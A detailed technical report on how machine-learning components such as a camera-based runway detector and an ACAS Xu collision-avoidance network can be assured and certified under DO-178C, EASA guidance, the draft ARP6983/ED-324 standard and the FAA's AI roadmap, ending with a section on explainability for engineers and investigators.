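# Methods for Explaining and Assuring Machine-Learning Models in Certified Aerospace Systems

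## How aircraft software is certified, and why learned models do not fit

Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that an aircraft or its equipment meets the safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants it in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grants it in the European Union. An applicant, usually the manufacturer, agrees with the authority on which rules apply and how it will show that the design meets them. It then submits evidence from safety analyses and from ground and flight tests, along with extensive documentation of how engineers developed each onboard computer. Ground-based air traffic control systems go through a comparable process under separate standards.

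In machine learning, an engineer chooses a general form of program, usually a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists the functions that have drawn aircraft makers to machine learning, including vision-based navigation, obstacle sensing, speech-to-text and autonomous flight. Classical programming can hardly support these functions. But the rules for what evidence software needs come from decades when people specified and wrote every line. Researchers, manufacturers and authorities have proposed many ways to supply equivalent evidence for a learned model, from explanations of its outputs to mathematical proofs about its behavior in small regions of its input space. The value of each method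 depends on which part of the existing certification scheme it has to replace.

### Failure conditions and their probabilities

The scheme starts with failure conditions. A failure condition is a condition that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to, together with its effect on the aircraft and on people. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the August 2024 advisory circular on system safety in large aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and gives an acceptable probability for all but the mildest. The last column of the table shows the development assurance level (DAL) for each class.

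| Failure condition | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers or cabin crew | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less ("probable") | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less ("remote") | C |
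| Hazardous | A crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less ("extremely remote") | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, normally with loss of the aeroplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less ("extremely improbable") | A |

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition comes from dividing an allowed accident rate among those conditions. In the 1960s the British authority, then working on Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the authority assumed that there were no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. *New Challenges In Certification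 For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) derives the same number from fleet size. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours, and if none of a hundred catastrophic conditions is to occur in that time, each can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Modern fleets fly far more than that. The FAA has kept the figure because the safety achieved in service with it has been acceptable, but it warns applicants that the number alone does not prove compliance if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

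In addition to the probability requirements, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Two copies of the same neural network will make the same errors on the same image, so under this definition they provide no redundancy against those errors.

### From hazard to assurance level

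Probabilities of this kind suit pumps, relays and circuit boards, which break at rates that engineers know from service. Software fails when an input exposes a mistake in its requirements, design or code, rather than through wear. An applicant can find such mistakes in a simple device by testing it exhaustively. The FAA concedes that exhaustive testing of a complex device may be impossible, because nobody can enumerate the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. It therefore accepts development assurance, which consists of planned and systematic actions that give enough confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors. The DAL sets how rigorous those actions must be.

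SAE International, an engineering standards body, sets out the usual procedure for determining a DAL in ARP4754 and the accompanying analysis methods in ARP4761. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) describe the steps in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and divide them among systems and subsystems. For each function, they identify how it could fail, whether by loss or by wrong output, and how severe the result would be. The severity determines the DAL and the safety requirements the subsystem must satisfy. The applicant then agrees with the authority on a means of compliance, which is a method the authority accepts for showing that a requirement is met.

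Even insiders have disagreed about how the development assurance level (DAL) relates to the required probabilities. When EASA proposed amending its guidance in NPA 2016-07, Airbus objected that assigning an assurance level was not a safety objective. EASA partially accepted the comment and replied that, for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process, for instance DAL A.

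### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C is the assurance standard for aircraft software, published jointly by RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, where it is called ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance, but not the only one. The standard sets out objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and the evidence needed to show that they have been met. The number of objectives depends on the software's assurance level. The previous edition, DO-178B, had 66 for level A, 65 for B, 57 for C and 28 for D, and required people other than the developers to carry out some of the checks.

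Suppose the aircraft must inhibit reverse thrust unless it is on the ground. Engineers write this as a software requirement and refine it into more detailed ones until a programmer can turn each into code. Reviewers compare every stage with the one before. Links lead from each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check it and the results of those tests, and from each line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Durand and colleagues write that this two-way traceability ensures that the code fulfils every requirement and that none of it is extraneous.

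Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure which parts of the code they exercised. This measure is called structural coverage. Level A software requires a strict form called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "weight on wheels AND thrust levers at idle", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

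Rushby points out that MC/DC serves three purposes. It makes testing thorough. It forces developers to write very detailed requirements, because tests based on vague ones would never reach every branch of the code. It also exposes code that no requirement calls for, which might run and do something nobody intended. DO-178B did not spell out these purposes, and Rushby worries that a substitute method might serve only the obvious one, thorough testing.

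This approach has a good record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. He credits the record partly to factors outside the standard, including a conservative industry that changes its designs slowly and investigates every accident, and a novel technology cannot rely on those factors. In the two later Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the code matched its requirements, but those requirements wrongly allowed the flight-control function to act on a single sensor, which was faulty.

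### Two learned components

This report uses a camera-based runway detector as an example throughout. During the approach, a neural network marks where the runway lies in the camera's image, for instance by its four corners. Conventional software can then calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway and pass it to the pilot or the autopilot. Durand and colleagues put a function of this kind through a notional hazard analysis. They class "runway not detected" as major, which means level C, with a required probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach; the network does not operate the controls, and conventional subsystems bound and monitor its output. Their figure is not directly comparable with the FAA's, which is per flight hour. Their entry also covers only a missed runway. A detector that marks a taxiway as the runway with high confidence would need a separate entry, quite possibly at a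 higher level, because wrong output is often more serious than no output, as Rushby notes.

The other example is a collision-avoidance network based on ACAS Xu, a system for uncrewed aircraft that advises a turn when another aircraft comes too close. The system's designers computed good advice for a very large number of encounters in advance and stored it in a table. Researchers then trained small neural networks to reproduce the table in much less memory. Each network takes a handful of numbers, such as the distance and bearing of the intruder and the speeds and headings of both aircraft, and scores five options (no action, or a gentle or sharp turn to either side). Unlike the runway detector, it has few inputs, each with a physical meaning, and its intended answers are already in a table. These two differences matter for nearly every method.

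### No failure probability for software

DO-178C requires software to be correct and does not convert a software level into a failure rate. *Introduction to DO-178C*, by Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, explains that there is no agreed way to calculate how often design errors will cause failures, so the industry settled on processes that find and remove them. A table in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists a failure rate beside each level, such as less than one failure in a billion hours for level A, but these rates apply to the aircraft's failure conditions, not to the software.

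Rushby calls the resulting gap a conundrum. More severe failure conditions demand lower rates, the standard responds with more checks of correctness, and it contains no argument that the checks deliver the rates. The most promising answer he finds goes back to Bertolino and Strigini and to Littlewood. On their view assurance raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software contributes nothing to the risk, so that on any one demand

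P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure, given that it is imperfect).

As a hypothetical example, if a rigorous process leaves one chance in a thousand that a dangerous flaw remains, and software with such a flaw fails on one demand in a million, the chance that such a flaw causes a failure on any given demand is 10⁻⁹. The process accounts for a factor of a thousand in that figure, without anyone measuring a failure rate as small as 10⁻⁹.

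For the runway detector this arithmetic collapses. Its developers have run it on test images and seen it miss some, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1. The first factor drops out, and the whole burden falls on the second, a plain error rate that somebody has to measure or bound. No amount of additional review will restore the lost factor. (A small network with few inputs is a more hopeful case, since a proof that it lacks one particular flaw is at least conceivable.)

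The FAA's definitions of failure and error do not cover such misses well either. The agency defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, and an error as a mistake by crew, maintenance staff or developers. A detector that misses one runway in ten thousand has not broken, and its development may contain no identifiable mistake to correct. Durand and colleagues therefore ask for both a development process that suits the DAL and a computed probability of failure over the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the component has to work. They add that EASA regards the probability as necessary but not sufficient. That seems right, but it means the applicant must establish a probability that DO-178C does not require for any software.

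### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The first problem is that a requirement such as "detect the runway at three nautical miles in daylight" is easy to write but far too coarse to program from. Vidot and colleagues doubt that any text or model could define every way a runway may look, given variations in weather, light and sensor behavior. Developers therefore collect images, up to millions of them, hoping that the data will supply what the requirements leave out. The data set becomes part of the specification, and someone has to show that it is correct and that it represents the operational design domain (ODD).

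Traceability also fails, for three reasons given by Durand and colleagues. First, a network may contain millions of weights, and different inputs use different subsets of them, so nobody can isolate the effect of one weight on the output. Second, the weights do not derive from physics or from a requirement, whereas an engineer can explain what the numbers in a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating position from noisy sensors) represent. Third, the network's intermediate results seldom correspond to anything a reviewer could name. The links from code to requirements are also missing, so developers cannot use them to argue that the software contains nothing extraneous.

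DO-178C already has a category, the parameter data item, for data that influence how software behaves, and a model's weights could be classified that way. This would put the weights under version control and protect them from corruption, but it would not help a reviewer decide whether a weight of 0.173 should have been 0.174.

Neural networks meet structural coverage requirements too easily. For each artificial neuron, the code that runs a typical image network multiplies and adds in loops, then tests whether the sum is negative and, if so, replaces it with zero. One photograph is varied enough to send some neurons down each branch of that test, so a single image can bring coverage close to 100 per cent. A network with random weights, which detects nothing, would score just as well. High coverage therefore serves none of Rushby's three purposes. The testing is not thorough, tests can reach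 every branch even if the requirements lack detail, and any unintended behaviour is in the weights, where a search for unreachable code cannot find it.

The remaining difficulty is that a learned component's behaviour is determined by data rather than by instructions, as in classical software. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a French industrial working group, draws this contrast and distinguishes three ways a trained model can miss its intended function. The chosen family of models may contain nothing close enough to that function, the training data are only a sample and may favour the wrong member of the family, or the training procedure may stop short of the best member the data would allow. None of these is a coding mistake, and all of them can occur in a program that passes every DO-178C check. Mislabelled or biased data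 can also add unintended behaviour, as Vidot and colleagues warn, and the usual activities neither measure nor prevent it.

Learned models are also harder to maintain, for the same reason. When a developer modifies approved software, the FAA expects an analysis of what the change affects and which checks it requires. The developer can list the lines that a correction changes in conventional code, but retraining a network on a few hundred additional images may change every weight, including those that worked well before.

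The regulations do not ban learned models. Vidot and colleagues expect no change to them, provided that learning is complete before installation, because they require only that a system perform its intended function safely in all foreseeable conditions. The gap is in the accepted ways of showing that a system meets this requirement. An applicant may propose another way, but in Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) requires that the alternative ensure a level of software safety equivalent to that of the recognised standard. Equivalence is hard to argue while the purpose of each of the standard's objectives remains unwritten. EASA, the FAA, SAE and EUROCAE have been working on guidance specific to learned components.

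### Two common misunderstandings

Once developers freeze a neural network's weights, the network is a fixed formula, and the models that Durand and colleagues consider always give the same output for the same input. Rounding and parallel hardware can disturb this slightly, as they can in other numerical software. Even so, people often say that neural networks are unfit for aircraft because they are not deterministic, and Delseny and colleagues come close to this when they call learning-based algorithms "fundamentally stochastic". Chance does enter during training, through random starting weights and the sample of data that the developers happened to collect. The probability in "one miss in ten thousand approaches" comes from which pictures the camera happens to take.

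Determinism lets engineers repeat a test and investigators replay an incident, but it does not make the network predictable on untested inputs. Durand and colleagues count local instability, where a small change in input produces a large change in output, among the major failure modes of learned models. A correct answer on one image is therefore weak evidence that the network will be correct on a second image that looks identical to a person.

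Contrary to the other misunderstanding, a learned component need not keep learning in flight. Systems that do so exist in research, under the name of online learning, but Delseny et al., Vidot et al. and Durand et al. all consider only models whose training ends before they enter service. Durand et al. object to online learning because after the first in-flight update the aircraft would be running a model that nobody had verified. An airline can still record images in service and send them to the developer, but any model trained on them is a new version of the software and needs approval like any other change.

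### A scale for maturity

Many methods are meant to repair some part of this chain, ranging from those tried in a single experiment to established practice. This report grades them on its own four-step scale, given below, which no authority recognizes.

1. Research data only: researchers have tried the method on general benchmarks, such as pictures of handwritten digits, and on no aviation task.
2. Aviation use case: someone has tried it on an aviation task, such as runway images or collision-avoidance advice, and published what happened.
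3. Named in guidance or a standard: an authority or a standards body names the method in a published document as something that applicants may or should use.
4. Accepted in an approval project: an authority has accepted evidence from the method when it approved an actual product.

A method receives the highest step for which there is evidence, even if evidence for a lower step is missing. It can therefore be at step 3 because a committee wrote it into a document, even if no one has published a trial of it on an aircraft function. The scale records acceptance rather than merit, so MC/DC would be at step 4 for conventional software even though it reveals almost nothing about a neural network. Acceptance holds only for the function and DAL for which the authority granted it, so evidence that sufficed for a level D advisory display sets no precedent for a level A flight control.

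## What regulators and standards bodies ask of a learned component

In autumn 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA had general binding rules specifically for learned components. Applicants worked instead from guidance, drafts and research. These documents all use the same phrases, so it is easy to mistake a proposal for a requirement.

EASA's framework began as research with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing camera-based flight aids. In 2020 they published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), a study of how an applicant might justify a neural network that guides an aircraft to a runway. A second report in 2021 dealt largely with the stages after training. EASA built the ideas into a concept paper, first issued in December 2021. Issue 02 of that paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), still includes the landing system among its use cases.

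Issue 02 is not generally binding, and EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. It can still matter in an individual project, because EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and one applicant settle a point that the ordinary rules leave open. EASA has also begun to turn the guidance into regulatory text through a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. SAE and EUROCAE are jointly drafting an industry standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The FAA published a roadmap in 2024.

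| Document | Kind | Standing in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 108 | Binding law | Act in force since August 2024; works through aviation rules |
| CoDANN reports (2020, 2021) | Research | No regulatory force |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (2024) | Guidance | Final text; EASA can invoke it in a project |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (2026) | Draft guidance | Comments closed in August 2026 |
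| NPA 2025-07 | Draft regulatory material | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's replies pending |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft industry standard | Target date 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | Agency work plan | Places no duties on applicants |

### Four building blocks

EASA groups its objectives into four building blocks. In one of these, the trustworthiness analysis, the applicant describes what the system does and for whom, then assesses its safety, information security and ethics. Every applicant must complete this analysis in full, but the depth of the other blocks depends on how critical the application is and how much authority the system has.

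The AI assurance block contains learning assurance, which makes up most of the technical work. It also contains development explainability and data recording for in-service monitoring and accident investigation. The human factors block covers operational explainability and how a person and the system share a task.

Under AI safety risk mitigation, EASA accepts that an applicant may not be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective in the assurance and human factors blocks, and requires the applicant to address the remaining risk by other means. For the runway detector, conventional software could check the network's answer against the satellite position and reject a runway that appears a mile from its mapped location. EASA gives this block two of the paper's 283 pages, compared with nearly forty for learning assurance. That balance looks odd, since developers already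 know the network will sometimes be wrong and much of the safety case may depend on the systems around it.

### AI Levels

Besides the DAL, an applicant encounters a second scale, the AI Level, which describes how much authority the system has. At Level 1, a person makes every decision and performs every action. At Level 2, the system can select and perform actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority. The table applies these levels to a collision-avoidance function.

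| AI Level | EASA's description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | A display highlights an intruder's likely path |
| 1B | Assistance in decision and action selection | The system recommends a turn and the pilot flies it |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | The system flies the turn to serve the pilot's plan, and the pilot can cancel it |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Pilot and system work out an avoidance plan together |
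| 3A | Advanced automation, safeguarded by a human | The system turns by itself while a remote supervisor can step in |
| 3B | Advanced automation, unsupervised | The system turns by itself and nobody is watching |

In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for systems that process information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision.

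The AI Level and the DAL can diverge. A Level 1A display that misleads a pilot on final approach could need level C assurance, while a Level 3B function that dims the cabin lights might need almost none. The same network, with the same weights, can also change AI Level depending on how its output is used. The runway detector is at Level 1 if it draws a box on a screen, and at Level 2 if its output steers the autopilot under the pilot's supervision. This changes the evidence needed about the human role, and possibly the severity of a failure.

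### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA defines learning assurance as all the planned and systematic actions that substantiate, with adequate confidence, that the developers of an AI/ML constituent have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, that the constituent meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance", and that it generalises sufficiently well and is sufficiently robust.

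Much of this wording comes from the definition of development assurance, but the phrase about performance is new. Because the component will be wrong at some rate, the phrase makes that rate part of the requirement. The wording gives no numbers for "adequate" and "sufficient", so the applicant and the authority have to agree on them for each function.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements through design to code and back up through tests of ever larger assemblies. Development of a network follows a W, because developers train the network on one kind of computer and run it on another. The first V runs down to training and up to a verified model. The second runs down to building the version that will fly and up to a verified constituent. The steps for the runway detector are as follows.

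1. Requirements. Engineers derive the constituent's requirements from those of the landing system: the distance at which it must find the runway, the permitted error in each corner, the acceptable rate of misses. They also define the operational design domain (ODD).
2. Data management. Developers collect, label and prepare images, and check that they are correct, complete and representative of the ODD. They split them into a training set that adjusts the weights, a validation set for choosing between candidate models, and a test set that they keep out of both activities.
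3. Learning process management. Before training, the developers select and justify the type of network, the training algorithm, the function that scores its errors and the measures of success. They also state a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may do on unseen data from the ODD than on the data they used.
4. Training. Developers run the algorithm and record the result. They check whether the model is too simple to fit the task or has fitted accidents of its particular sample.
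5. Verification of the learning process. Engineers measure the trained model on the test set, disturb its inputs with glare or blur, and check the bound from step 3.
6. Implementation. Software engineers convert the trained model into the form that the aircraft's computer will run, called the inference model. They may store the weights with fewer digits or remove connections to make it faster.
7. Verification and integration of the inference model. Because the conversion may have altered some answers, engineers repeat the tests on the target hardware. They then join the model to the software that prepares the camera image and interprets the output.
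8. Independent verification of data and learning. People who did not build the model confirm that the team managed the data and the learning steps as planned. They do this late because problems in steps 5 to 7 often send the team back for more images.
9. Verification of requirements. Engineers test the constituent against the requirements from step 1, after which ordinary system-level procedures take over.

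EASA calls the bounded package that goes through these steps the AI/ML constituent. It needed this layer between the system and the individual item of software or hardware because existing guidance still works at the system level but not at the item level. At least one item in the constituent contains a learned model. Conventional code around the model, such as the code that resizes camera images, remains subject to DO-178C.

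The W-shaped process replaces traceability from requirements to lines of code with traceability from requirements to data, from data to a trained model and from the model to measured performance. This recovers much of what is lost when requirements cannot be traced to code. An investigator could ask why the team included few images of wet runways at dusk and expect a documented answer. Testing on held-out images also partly substitutes for structural coverage, because it measures how the network performs on inputs that were not used to develop it.

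The nine steps have no equivalent to the search for unintended function in DO-178C, where a reviewer can identify code that no requirement justifies and have it removed. Robustness tests and explanations may reveal something a network should not have learned, such as finding runways by the colour of the grass beside them, but nobody can list everything the network learned. EASA lists the absence of unintended behaviour among the challenges its guidance must address.

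Current methods also cannot fully meet the requirements of several steps. EASA writes that AI technology may not yet be able to meet some of the agency's objectives, and it looks to research, including the European project MLEAP, to supply the missing means of compliance.

### The current limits

Because of these gaps, Issue 02 restricts what EASA will initially accept. For supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, an AI/ML constituent may not contain any item at DAL A or B. Both the runway detector and the collision-avoidance network use supervised learning. For unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for structure in unlabelled data, the agency will accept only DAL D items, on the grounds that some anticipated means of compliance, such as generalisation bounds, are even less mature there. Issue 02 does not yet address reinforcement learning, in which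 a model improves by trial and error.

Under existing practice, when a dangerous condition can arise only if two independent items both fail, the applicant can sometimes develop each item to a lower level than the condition alone would demand. EASA also does not allow this reduction for items within an AI/ML constituent. A manufacturer facing a hazardous failure condition therefore cannot put two different networks in one constituent, assign each to level C and claim that together they meet level B.

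The hazard analysis determines whether the runway detector falls within EASA's limit. Durand and colleagues assigned level C to a missed runway, which is within that limit. If falsely detecting a runway were classified as hazardous and the applicant could not contain the error outside the network, the detector would need level B, which EASA does not accept at present.

EASA set the limits because operational experience is scarce, and it promises to revisit them as experience grows. That is sensible, but the experience will come from level C and D functions. Ten thousand uneventful hours with an advisory display are weak evidence for a flight control whose failure must be at least a thousand times rarer.

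### What Proposed Issue 03 may change

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason over explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 applications.

The rule on assurance levels may also loosen. An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes a proposal called "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally counted the harm from a system's failures but given no credit for the accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, an applicant who demonstrates that a learned component makes the whole operation safer could develop it to an assurance level one step lower. An EASA board would decide each case. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions and could not take a component below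 a set minimum level.

The case for this is strongest where pilots have no help today. A small aircraft with an imperfect warning of other traffic may be safer than one with no warning, and if level C work makes the device unaffordable, the owner will fly without it. But to estimate the net benefit, the applicant needs to know how often the network errs in real use and how pilots respond, and nobody knows this before the product enters service. The blog post mentions a partial remedy, "shadow operations", in which the system runs on real flights to gather data. Such flights would measure errors well but would reveal less about how much pilots come to rely on the system.

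The post does not mention the bar on DAL A and B, and a one-level reduction would not necessarily conflict with it. A function that needs level B could qualify for level C, which would put it within the old limit even though it is more dangerous than the functions that limit previously allowed. Until EASA adopts a final text, Issue 02 remains its last settled position, and an applicant would be unwise to plan on anything more generous.

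For Level 3, the same post describes two substitutes for a pilot watching the system. With remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring as a human would. Delegated oversight moves part of the assurance problem to the overseeing system, which has to detect failures its designers may not have foreseen.

### NPA 2025-07 and the AI Act

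Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For aircraft and aviation equipment, the Act mostly works indirectly. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes further rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and uncrewed aircraft. The requirements will therefore reach manufacturers through aviation rules and the authority they already deal with.

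EASA's response is rulemaking task RMT.0742. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and divide it into four subtasks. EASA first proposes a general framework, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. It then adapts the rules of the domains that Article 108 covers, followed by those of other domains, such as aerodromes. The list of texts to amend contains 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks, from initial airworthiness to ground handling.

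NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes the general framework, which consists of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness with means of compliance and guidance. According to AVweb, an aviation news site, the specifications cover assurance, ethics and human factors, and apply to systems that help people or share a task with them (Levels 1 and 2). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) adds that the proposal covers data-driven systems and allows for what EASA calls "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

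Even after adoption, the AI specifications would not be law. EASA issues detailed specifications on its own authority, and they become a practical obligation when the regulations for a particular domain bring them in. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to link them to those regulations, but on 10 September AVweb described it as yet to come. So in autumn 2026 no aircraft rule required an applicant to follow the AI specifications.

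The ethics objectives would look strangest to an avionics engineer. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 slide deck by David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows how the agency was fitting them to the Act. It lists human attachment to the system, personal data, unfair bias, societal and environmental impact, and loss of skill, and sets them beside the Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. Most of these objectives take little effort to meet for a runway detector. Loss of skill is an exception, because pilots who rely on the detector for years may become worse at judging an approach by eye, which they will need to do when the detector fails.

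Public comments on the NPA closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its replies, so there was no official account of what manufacturers and airlines objected to. Such replies can show where industry disagrees with the agency, as they did with Airbus over assurance levels, and these may be the first to show clearly what industry thinks of the DAL limits.

### The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard

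Authorities could eventually recognise ARP6983/ED-324 as a means of compliance, as they did with DO-178C. A joint committee of manufacturers, authorities and universities has worked on learned components since 2019. It first published a statement of concerns about existing standards, then a taxonomy in 2024. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls ED-324 the first international standard of industrial best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

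In August 2025, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee presented Draft 7 of *ARP6983 / ED-324* to an FAA meeting. The slides describe a learning-assurance process whose objectives vary in rigour with the effect of a failure. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems, but only supervised models that finish learning before they enter service. The usual hazard analysis comes first, and if it assigns an aircraft function a level above C, the applicant cannot use the standard.

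The draft defines a "machine learning constituent" much as EASA defines its AI/ML constituent, but also allows the constituent to be part of a single software or hardware item. The two sets of limits agree for aircraft but differ for ground systems, which use separate scales, SWAL and AL, on which 1 is the most demanding level.

| Source and type of learning | Aircraft (DAL) | Ground (SWAL) | Ground (AL) |
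|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 02, supervised | C or lower | 3 or lower | 4 or lower |
| EASA Issue 02, unsupervised | D | 4 | 5 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 Draft 7, supervised | C or lower | 2 or lower | 3 or lower |

An air traffic tool at SWAL 2 could thus fall within the draft standard but outside what EASA says it will initially accept. Either document may change before the two have to be used together.

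In its slides, the committee also describes a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, but it equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model stays within its permitted error rate. A runway detector that misses one runway in ten thousand could then count as correct software. This definition is workable, but it gives up the argument from probable perfection that Rushby favoured for conventional code. Level C would mean the same rigour of process for a network as for conventional code, but it would support different conclusions about them.

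The standard is behind schedule. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August. The committee then planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A report of use cases, planned for the second quarter of 2026, now has a target of June 2027. The report's delay matters to applicants because an objective such as "show that the data are representative" is hard to interpret without an example worked through for a real function.

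The draft also leaves out human factors and information security. Separate EUROCAE reports on these subjects have the same December target. A manufacturer that met every objective in the first edition would still have to satisfy EASA on both by other means.

### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for the agency's own work and, unlike EASA's concept paper, does not contain detailed objectives for applicants. Its principles include working within the existing aviation system, proceeding incrementally from lower-risk uses, and relying on industry consensus standards. It also refers to the "safety continuum", the FAA's long-standing practice of requiring less exhaustive evidence for a small private aircraft than for an airliner.

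The roadmap separates learned AI, whose training ends before use, from learning AI, which continues to change in operation and would need continuing assurance. EASA's Issue 02 and the SAE and EUROCAE draft both concentrate on learned AI, so the two authorities take similar positions on this point.

Another FAA principle is to avoid personifying AI and to treat it as a tool for which designers and users are responsible. EASA also keeps the end user accountable at Levels 1 and 2, but it uses terms that personify AI, such as "teaming" and "collaboration". The difference could matter in an accident inquiry. If a pilot and a Level 2B system "shared" a decision, investigators will need to know exactly which part each performed, which the term "team" does not specify.

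The FAA has continued the work through technical exchange meetings with industry, including the August 2025 meeting at which the committee presented Draft 7. Because the FAA relies on consensus standards, the delay to ARP6983 causes more difficulty in the United States than in Europe, where EASA can use its own published objectives in the meantime. An applicant to the FAA can still propose a method for a particular product, but the applicant and the agency must negotiate more of the technical content themselves.

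A manufacturer seeking approval from both authorities will probably build its evidence around the W-shaped process and the draft standard, since they require much the same engineering work. EASA will also require material on ethics, human factors and security. The manufacturer should keep the evidence for each function separate, because EASA's requirements depend partly on an AI Level that has no counterpart in the FAA's roadmap, and neither authority has committed to accepting the other's judgement of what counts as "sufficient" generalisation.

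## Explaining a model to engineers, certifiers and investigators

The records of the W-shaped process show an authority how a team built a runway detector and how often it errs on test images, but not which parts of an image lead to its output or whether it has learned anything unintended. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining learned models, and some hope to use them as certification evidence.

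EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators want a detailed account of the model and can spend weeks studying it. EASA calls what they need development and post-operation explainability. It separately covers the information that pilots and controllers need while they work.

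### EASA's objectives

Three of the nine objectives in this part of EASA's guidance concern explanation in the ordinary sense. The applicant lists the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise. It then works out what each group needs, and selects and documents suitable methods. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect bias that remains in the model, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. Five more objectives deal with confidence estimates and runtime monitors, which indicate whether an output can be trusted at a given moment rather than how the model produced it. EASA expects every AI Level to need this work, so its depth depends mainly on how critical the function is.

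Under the ninth objective, recorded data should let an airline monitor how safely its crews use the system, let the manufacturer notice when operating conditions drift from those it assumed, and let official investigators reconstruct an accident. For accident investigation, an airborne system needs a crashworthy memory that keeps the sequence of inputs and outputs without electrical power. The system may also have to record what the crew said and did, so that investigators can tell when cooperation between the crew and the system broke down.

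Because a frozen network is deterministic, investigators who recover the images and the exact software version can run it again on the ground and apply any explanation method, including methods invented after the aircraft entered service. This makes the stored images more valuable than a stored explanation, but they take up a lot of memory. A frame of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours occupies about 0.8 megabytes uncompressed, so ten frames per second would fill 28 gigabytes in an hour. Lossy compression saves space but alters the pixels, so the network might produce a different output on replay.

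### Traceability, transparency and explanation

Vidot and colleagues see explanation as a way to restore some of the confidence lost when a learned model breaks the chain of traceability. Explanation does not restore traceability itself, because it describes, after training, how some inputs relate to some outputs. For example, an explanation could correctly show that a detector relies on the runway's edges without showing why any particular weight has its value.

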